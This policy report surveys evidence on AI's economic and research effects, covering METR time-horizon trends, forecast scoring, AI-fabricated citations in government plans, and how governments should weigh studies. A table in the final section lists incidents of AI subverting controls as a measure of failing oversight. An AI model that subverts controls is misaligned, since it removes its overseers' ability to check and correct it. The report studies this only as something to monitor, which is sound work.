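They call METR's report the biggest reason for the change. Extrapolating workers' own reports of uplift would have given a forecast of mid-2028. But METR wouldn't be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its earlier rate. Applying the same 80% share to that range implies that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 (1.3^0.8 and 3^0.8). METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

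### Trends measured without uplift studies

Forecasters can avoid relying on uplift studies by extrapolating what AI can do on its own. METR defines a model's time horizon as how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

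The time horizon depends on how long people take to do tasks and how often models complete them alone. Neither input comes from an uplift study, so tasks withheld from those studies can't bias the time horizon. METR also tested work that is harder to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests of AI useful, and that models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. The finding about AI-designed tests depends on the staff's opinions, but not on an uplift study.

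To estimate how much these abilities speed up research, a forecaster again needs evidence about uplift. A model that can finish a 27-hour programming task may save little time in a laboratory where people spend most of their day deciding what to try next. Forecasters also have to guess the time horizon at which human programmers would become unnecessary. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), Kokotajlo cut that estimate from three years to one after being impressed by a single new model.

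The estimates of how long tasks take people are uncertain too, although this affects AI's estimated time horizons more than their rate of growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data, which averages only people's successful attempts. Counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error would shift the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by just over four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR had timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which could distort the trend.

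Each doubling of the time horizon also does not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long 228 tasks take people with how well 26 AI models did on them. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who includes the easy stretch in the trend may overestimate the speed of later progress.

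A faster trend doesn't show that AI is speeding up research either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The acceleration began around 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models improved two to three times as fast as others. New training methods could explain this even if AI didn't help with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR measured Anthropic's acceleration against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. That period already includes much of the reasoning era, but other new methods could still explain part of the later speedup.

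The sharpest criticism of these trends concerns ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating the trends gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

Part of the gap probably comes from the extrapolation, since METR measured 27 hours in November at only 50% success, an easier standard. Some real assignments may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But the criticism still matters even if the gap is much smaller. If both measures doubled every 3.6 months, a 133-fold gap would put real work about two years behind. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October. If that continued, the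 delay would keep growing, but four months is too short a period to judge a trend with much confidence.

### Several forecasts from one exposure score

Acemoglu and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* both used the 2023 exposure scores by Eloundou and colleagues to estimate the share of tasks that AI could affect. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), which builds on Acemoglu's framework, also used these scores, and counted a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities. If the scores are a third too high, all three forecasts are too high for the same reason, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

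The same problem affects job forecasts that use these scores. Suppose three forecasts each have an uncertainty of 30% from the exposure score and 20% from everything else, or about 36% combined. Averaging the three would reduce this to 21% if their errors were independent, but only to 32% if they all used the same exposure score. A fourth forecast with a separate measure of exposure would add more information than several new ones that use the same score.

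Even with a perfect exposure score, a forecaster can't tell how many jobs will disappear. Suppose AI lets 80 people produce what 100 used to. If lower prices lead customers to buy 10% more, the employer needs 88 people, but if they buy 30% more, it needs 104.

### How far one study should move a forecast

A forecaster who suspects a study of bias doesn't have to choose between believing it and ignoring it. Suppose the forecaster expects AI to speed up some kind of work by 10%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A new study then finds 40%, with a standard error of 5 points. The usual way to combine them weights each figure by one divided by the square of its uncertainty, as in a meta-analysis:

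(10 ÷ 10² + 40 ÷ 5²) ÷ (1 ÷ 10² + 1 ÷ 5²) = 34%

This calculation assumes that the study has no bias. Suppose the forecaster thinks its design could have pushed the result up or down, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The squares add, so the study's total uncertainty is √(5² + 15²), or about 15.8 points:

(10 ÷ 10² + 40 ÷ 15.8²) ÷ (1 ÷ 10² + 1 ÷ 15.8²) ≈ 19%

The combined uncertainty nearly doubles, from 4.5 points to 8.5. More studies help only if they don't all have the same bias:

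| Evidence | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One study, assuming no bias | 34% | 25% to 43% |
| One study, allowing for bias | 19% | 2% to 35% |
| Ten such studies with the same bias | 19% | 3% to 35% |
| Ten such studies with unrelated biases | 34% | 25% to 43% |

Doubt about a study makes the forecast less certain and moves it back towards what the forecaster believed before. The estimate falls in this example because the forecaster started with a low expectation, not because the forecaster assumed the study's result was too high. If the forecaster had expected 60%, with the same standard deviation, the combined estimate would have been 44% without the allowance for bias and 54% with it.

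This is usually the right place to start with research on AI, because the biases in that research run both ways. Studies can understate AI's usefulness when tasks are withheld from them and overstate it when they don't count the time spent checking AI's work. A forecaster should lower a study's figure only with evidence that the study overstates the effect, and by how much. If similar studies have typically overstated the effect by 10 percentage points, the forecaster can enter 30% instead of 40%, which gives an estimate of about 16%.

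The allowance of 15 points is a judgement, and it may be too small for a study that relies on workers' own impressions. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by almost 40 points.

### Scoring earlier forecasts

Some forecasts of AI's abilities are now old enough to check. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of being between 15 and 40 hours. The longest measured by then was about five hours. A month later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours instead.

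METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original forecast and far below the revised one. The comparison isn't exact, because METR has since added harder tasks and the year isn't over. But Cotra raised the forecast partly because of an estimate whose confidence interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, was also compatible with the old trend. The new model's other achievements may have justified some increase, but raising the forecast to over 100 hours now looks like an overreaction.

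In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project graded their own *AI 2027* scenario, published in spring 2025, and judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. At 75%, reaching an Automated Coder would take 28 months instead of the scenario's 21, putting it in mid-2027. The scenario's predictions about coding were more accurate than its prediction that China would bring its AI projects together by mid-2026. Public attention to AI also rose less than expected on the survey measure they had chosen. Part of the shortfall in pace arose because they had lowered their estimate of the uplift AI was already providing when the scenario began.

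Three months later, they thought METR's estimate put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. Even a good forecaster will sometimes see a 4% event happen, and METR's estimate could be wrong, so one miss proves little. But the miss is a reason to suspect that the forecasts were too narrow. Kokotajlo's August forecast gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range, from largely the same model and evidence, ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

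The growth forecasts will take longer to score. Acemoglu's runs for ten years from 2024, and its gain of 0.07% a year is probably too small ever to detect in official statistics. The five-year average of US labour productivity growth has moved between about 1.5% and 3% since the 1960s for many reasons besides AI. Anthropic's original estimate of 1.8% a year would roughly double recent growth, so a few years of data could be evidence for or against it, provided businesses adopted AI as widely as the calculation assumes.

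## Using the evidence in policy

Officials rarely read the studies behind a forecast. They usually rely on summaries, so when a study is discredited, somebody has to find every summary that used it.

### A discredited paper in two official documents

Two official bodies cited the MIT student's paper on materials scientists before the university disowned it. One was the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of the US Congress. The first version of its *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025), dated 27 March, used the paper as one of three examples. It repeated the claim that scientists with AI discovered 44% more materials, and added that the most productive scientists had gained most. In the other two studies, of programmers and customer service agents, less experienced workers gained most. The brief attributed this contrast to differences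 between the AI tools.

Five days later Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), made a similar point in *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025). She said that early studies had found the largest gains among lower-skilled workers, but that newer studies of complex work, such as scientific research, had found larger gains among high performers. She concluded that AI would probably increase inequality between workers even if it assisted more of them than it replaced.

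By then, MIT knew of the doubts about the paper, but the public did not. Still, neither document warned readers that the paper was unpublished work by a single student.

The Congressional Research Service removed the example on 16 May 2025, the day MIT made its statement, and added a note explaining why. This changed the brief's message, because the two remaining studies both found that less experienced workers gained most. The ECB's copy of Lagarde's speech still had no correction in July 2026. Her conclusion could still hold without the paper, since the speech also cites studies of entrepreneurs and investors, but it has less support than readers would assume from the footnotes.

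Software that looks for withdrawn papers might have missed both citations. The repository hosting Toner-Rodgers's *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) marked it as withdrawn on 20 May 2025. But the brief for Congress linked to a copy on Toner-Rodgers's website, and Lagarde's footnote gives a date almost a month before the repository received the paper. So a reliable check has to match authors and titles as well as links.

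### Scores that changed from run to run

Governments also use AI to produce their own evidence. In April 2026 Skills England published a standard classification of 3,350 occupational skills, meant to give employers, colleges and job centres a common language. One pilot tested whether the classification could help turn people's CVs into skills profiles, so mistakes in it could eventually affect the advice a jobseeker gets.

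Skills England used language models to score how important each skill is to each occupation. Its *Appendix B* (2026) reports that running the same prompt on the same data produced significantly different scores, even with GPT-5.4. The agency used cut-offs on these scores to decide which skills to link to a job, so a skill near a cut-off could be linked after one run but not the next.

Part of the problem was that the question was ambiguous. Suppose that 30% of programming jobs require a particular programming language, and that the language scores 90 out of 100 for importance in those jobs. A model asked for a single score could reasonably answer 90, for the jobs that need the language, or 27, for the average programming job (0.30 × 90). Skills England began asking for the two numbers separately, which made the scores much more consistent and brought them closer to a sample of independent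 ratings. The agency regenerated all its links between skills and occupations.

The independent ratings are the more important of these checks, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Skills England, a government agency, had planned another outside check against a large library of CVs, but its *Summary of methodology* (2026) explains that a licence was too complex and expensive. LinkedIn couldn't supply the detailed data the agency wanted either.

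### Invented references in government plans

In August 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a ten-year plan for its schools and universities. It had taken 18 months and cost more than C$755,000. Journalists then found that at least 15 of its roughly 450 references didn't exist. Plagiarism Today's *Education Plan Cites Nonexistent Sources* (2025) reports that one was a film, *Schoolyard Games*, which a university style guide had made up to show students how to format a citation.

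The education minister, Bernard Davis, said the errors did not affect the plan's credibility. VOCM (2025), a local radio station, quotes Paul Dinn, then in opposition, asking whether the government would only remove the citations or also review the passages that relied on them. Dinn's was the better response, because a false reference to the only study supporting a recommendation matters, even if a false reference to a film may not.

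After a change of government, Dinn became education minister and had to answer that question. The Independent's *PCs suggest A.I. errors in Education Accord originated within government* reports that the department blamed AI for the false references, took the plan off its website, hired an editing firm to review every citation and promised a corrected version for the new year. The plan's two academic leaders said they could only assume the errors had happened within government.

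The province soon had a second case. A C$1.6 million health staffing plan by the consultancy Deloitte cited several fake studies under real researchers' names, as Paoli (2025) reports in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*. The new government had said it was not prioritising a review of its AI policies, but after this case it agreed to one. A watchdog later said it couldn't investigate Deloitte's use of AI, as Brake (2026) reports in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*.

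South Africa's case did more damage to policy. The government published a draft national AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026, and the news outlet News24 found that it cited fictitious sources. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was unverified AI-generated citations, and promised consequences for those responsible (SAnews, *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy*, 2026).

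The redraft of South Africa's AI policy is due before cabinet by March 2027, and the public can comment only after that (van Rooyen, 2026, *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*). Consultation will therefore restart about a year late. In November 2026, officials told a parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new text (Whitehead, 2026, *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*).

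A spot check would probably have caught both problems. If 15 of 450 references are fake, checking 20 at random gives a 50% chance of finding at least one, and checking 50 gives an 83% chance. If a tenth are fake, checking 20 gives a nearly 90% chance. Checking all 450 references in the Newfoundland plan, at three minutes each, would have taken about three working days.

There seems to be no public record of an education ministry citing the retracted ChatGPT meta-analysis. Researchers cited it widely, so it may still have influenced officials through literature reviews or consultants' reports.

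### Should governments wait for better evidence?

People who agree that the evidence is poor still disagree about what to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts helped prepare, describes the choice of when to act as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may be stuck with measures that don't work, but people may suffer serious harm while governments wait for conclusive data.

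The case for waiting is strongest when a government would be spending public money on a product that may not help, such as an AI tutor in every classroom. The corrected average effect on learning is small, and the predicted effect is negative in about 41% of settings. Students could lose a year of learning that cancelling the contract wouldn't restore.

If the tutor does help, each year of delay denies students that benefit. Many will use chatbots at home anyway, without a teacher to guide them, so withholding the tutor seldom keeps students from using AI. These are good reasons to start testing soon, but they don't justify buying the tutor for everyone. Ministries also have less excuse for not knowing how AI affects learning than for not knowing most of its other effects, because schools hold their own exam results.

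Some roll-outs need less proof than others because they cost little and are easy to correct. In September 2026 Canada's government launched a C$13 million programme of free AI courses for up to a million college and university students and more than 50,000 school teachers (Friesen, 2026, *Ottawa puts $13 million into AI literacy*). The Canadian Teachers' Federation (2026) objected that the programme put adoption before safety. That is a fair objection to what the courses may encourage, but they cost about C$12 a person if they reach everyone, and the government can rewrite a bad lesson much more easily than it can replace an AI tutor that schools have built their teaching around.

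Requiring strong evidence before a roll-out holds back a company's product, but requiring it before a safety rule shifts the burden of proof to the regulator and holds back the rule. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that too high a standard leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. It notes that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

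The comparison with tobacco is limited because researchers already had strong evidence by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, and the tobacco companies were disputing it. Evidence about many of AI's risks is thin, so someone who asks for more may be right. The tobacco case is more relevant when a company has evidence about a risk and won't share it.

That can happen with AI, since a developer could call for proof that its models are dangerous while withholding the data that might provide it. Waiting may not produce conclusive evidence even if everyone cooperates. The trial with novices in biology, for example, was inconclusive.

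None of this shows that a particular safety rule would work. A badly designed rule could burden developers for years without preventing any harm, which is what worries those who want to wait. *Pitfalls* sensibly argues that the first rules should help governments find and study the risks. It sets out 15 goals of this kind and finds that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could do much more to meet them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of what AI researchers agree on, also asks governments to get more evidence from leading developers.

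More evidence can also give companies more influence if they supply most of it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of 2,664 public comments on proposed US rules and requests for information, describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a decision by supplying large amounts of complicated material. A regulator therefore needs staff who can check the submissions, or it will depend on whoever can afford to submit the most.

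### How much proof a decision needs

The proof a government should demand depends on what it stands to lose if the evidence is wrong. A simple rule gives the lowest chance of success at which acting is worthwhile:

minimum chance = loss if it fails ÷ (loss if it fails + gain if it works)

Suppose an AI tutor would bring a country £40 million in benefits, after costs, if it works. If it doesn't, the ministry loses £10 million under a contract it can cancel after a year, or £120 million under a ten-year contract. The tutor needs a 20% chance of working to justify the short contract (10 ÷ 50) and a 75% chance to justify the long one (120 ÷ 160). In the earlier example of a sponsor that ran three studies and released only a favourable one, the product had a 67% chance of working, which would justify the short contract but not the long one.

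The same rule can justify a cheap safety measure on weak evidence. If requiring developers to report dangerous incidents costs £5 million and could prevent £1 billion of harm, a 0.5% chance of success is enough to justify it. If the requirement also kept useful products off the market, at a cost of £500 million, it would need about a 50% chance. This reasoning is easy to abuse, because almost any measure passes if its supporters imagine a large enough disaster. They should have to explain how the measure would prevent the harm, and why they think the chance is 0.5% rather than a thousandth of that.

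Where effects vary from place to place, a staged trial is usually better than a national launch or more waiting. The government chooses at random which districts start first, and the others serve as the comparison group until they start. Employers already do something similar, and both studies that remain in the brief for Congress compared workers who got an AI tool early with workers who did not have it yet.

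Suppose a tutor's effect averages 0.20 standard deviations across districts, with a spread of 0.40, so that it does harm in about 31% of them. If the ministry launches the tutor everywhere and keeps it, students gain 0.20 on average. If it drops the tutor wherever it does harm, the average across all districts, including those that no longer use it, rises to about 0.28. Even with a standard error of 0.2 in each district's estimate, the average would be about 0.26.

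The ministry should record who uses chatbots in the districts that start later, so that it can correct for the effect of that use on the comparison. Before the first schools start, it should also publish the date and the test it will use to judge the tutor, so that officials who have already announced a success can't pick an exam that supports their claim.

### What to require, and who requires it already

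A government can refuse to rely on a study unless its authors meet the conditions below. No government appears to impose all of them on the evidence it uses about AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* cites a 2021 US memorandum instructing agencies to follow the best available science and data, but an instruction like that doesn't explain how to recognise a bad study.

Researchers should register their studies by publishing the plan before they collect data. Medical journals that follow the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors have required this for clinical trials since 2005. The American Economic Association's journals also require authors to register randomised trials, but authors can do so any time before they submit the paper, when they may already know the results. Neither rule covers a report that a company posts on its own website. A ministry could close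 that gap by ignoring unregistered trials when it chooses what to buy.

**Data access.** The association's journals also ask for data and code, but they make exceptions for confidential data, which would cover most companies' chat logs. The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by letting researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study certain risks. Regulators approve these researchers, whereas OpenAI itself approves those in its research exchange.

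**Disclosure of AI use.** The medical editors' rules require authors to disclose their use of AI when they submit a paper. But saying that they used ChatGPT is of little use if readers can't tell whether ChatGPT fixed the grammar or graded the outcome. Authors should say which model they used and who checked its work, separately for data collection, measurement, analysis and writing. Skills England comes close to this by naming the models used at many of its steps, printing some of its prompts and admitting where the results were unreliable.

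If AI measured or labelled a study's outcome, people should check a random sample from each group the study compares. Newfoundland's government has promised "human verification" whenever it uses AI, but its statement doesn't specify how much people must check. Somebody should look up every reference in an official plan and confirm that the source supports the sentence citing it.

Each official document needs a named person who rechecks its sources for retractions and other problems before any major decision. The Congressional Research Service showed that a correction can take less than a day. If a source fails this check, the same person should also work out which conclusions depended on it, as Dinn asked Newfoundland's government to do.

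A small university team may find these conditions harder to meet than a company with lawyers and data engineers, so applying them rigidly could leave governments with even more company research. It would be fairer to apply the conditions most strictly to evidence behind expensive or irreversible decisions, and to help independent teams pay for registration and data storage.

### Getting evidence from inside AI companies

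Governments know least about how much AI is speeding up AI research, because most of that work happens inside a few companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that would give governments more evidence.

Several of these would replace impressions with records. For example, time-tracking software could show what researchers do all day, so that nobody would have to ask them, or a language model, how much time AI saves. But each measure can mislead if read alone:

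| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether AI frees time or creates more checking | Staff may record their hours carelessly |
| Trials comparing people with AI | Whether AI helps safety research as much as other research | Models may change before the trial ends |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computers | Whether machines are replacing staff | It also rises when chips become more expensive |
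| Incidents of AI subverting controls | Whether oversight is failing | Fewer reports may mean worse monitoring |

Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions and the number of defects in its work also rises, that is more worrying than either change alone. They also want companies to track whether people can still review what AI produces, which speed figures don't measure.

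Chan and colleagues propose that companies start collecting the figures and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. None of this is legally required. Confidentiality would make companies more willing to report, but totals can hide how incidents are distributed among companies. A total of four could mean one incident at each of four companies, or four at a single company, which would suggest that company has a serious problem. A regulator would need to see each company's figures and have the right to inspect the records behind them, even if it published only the total.
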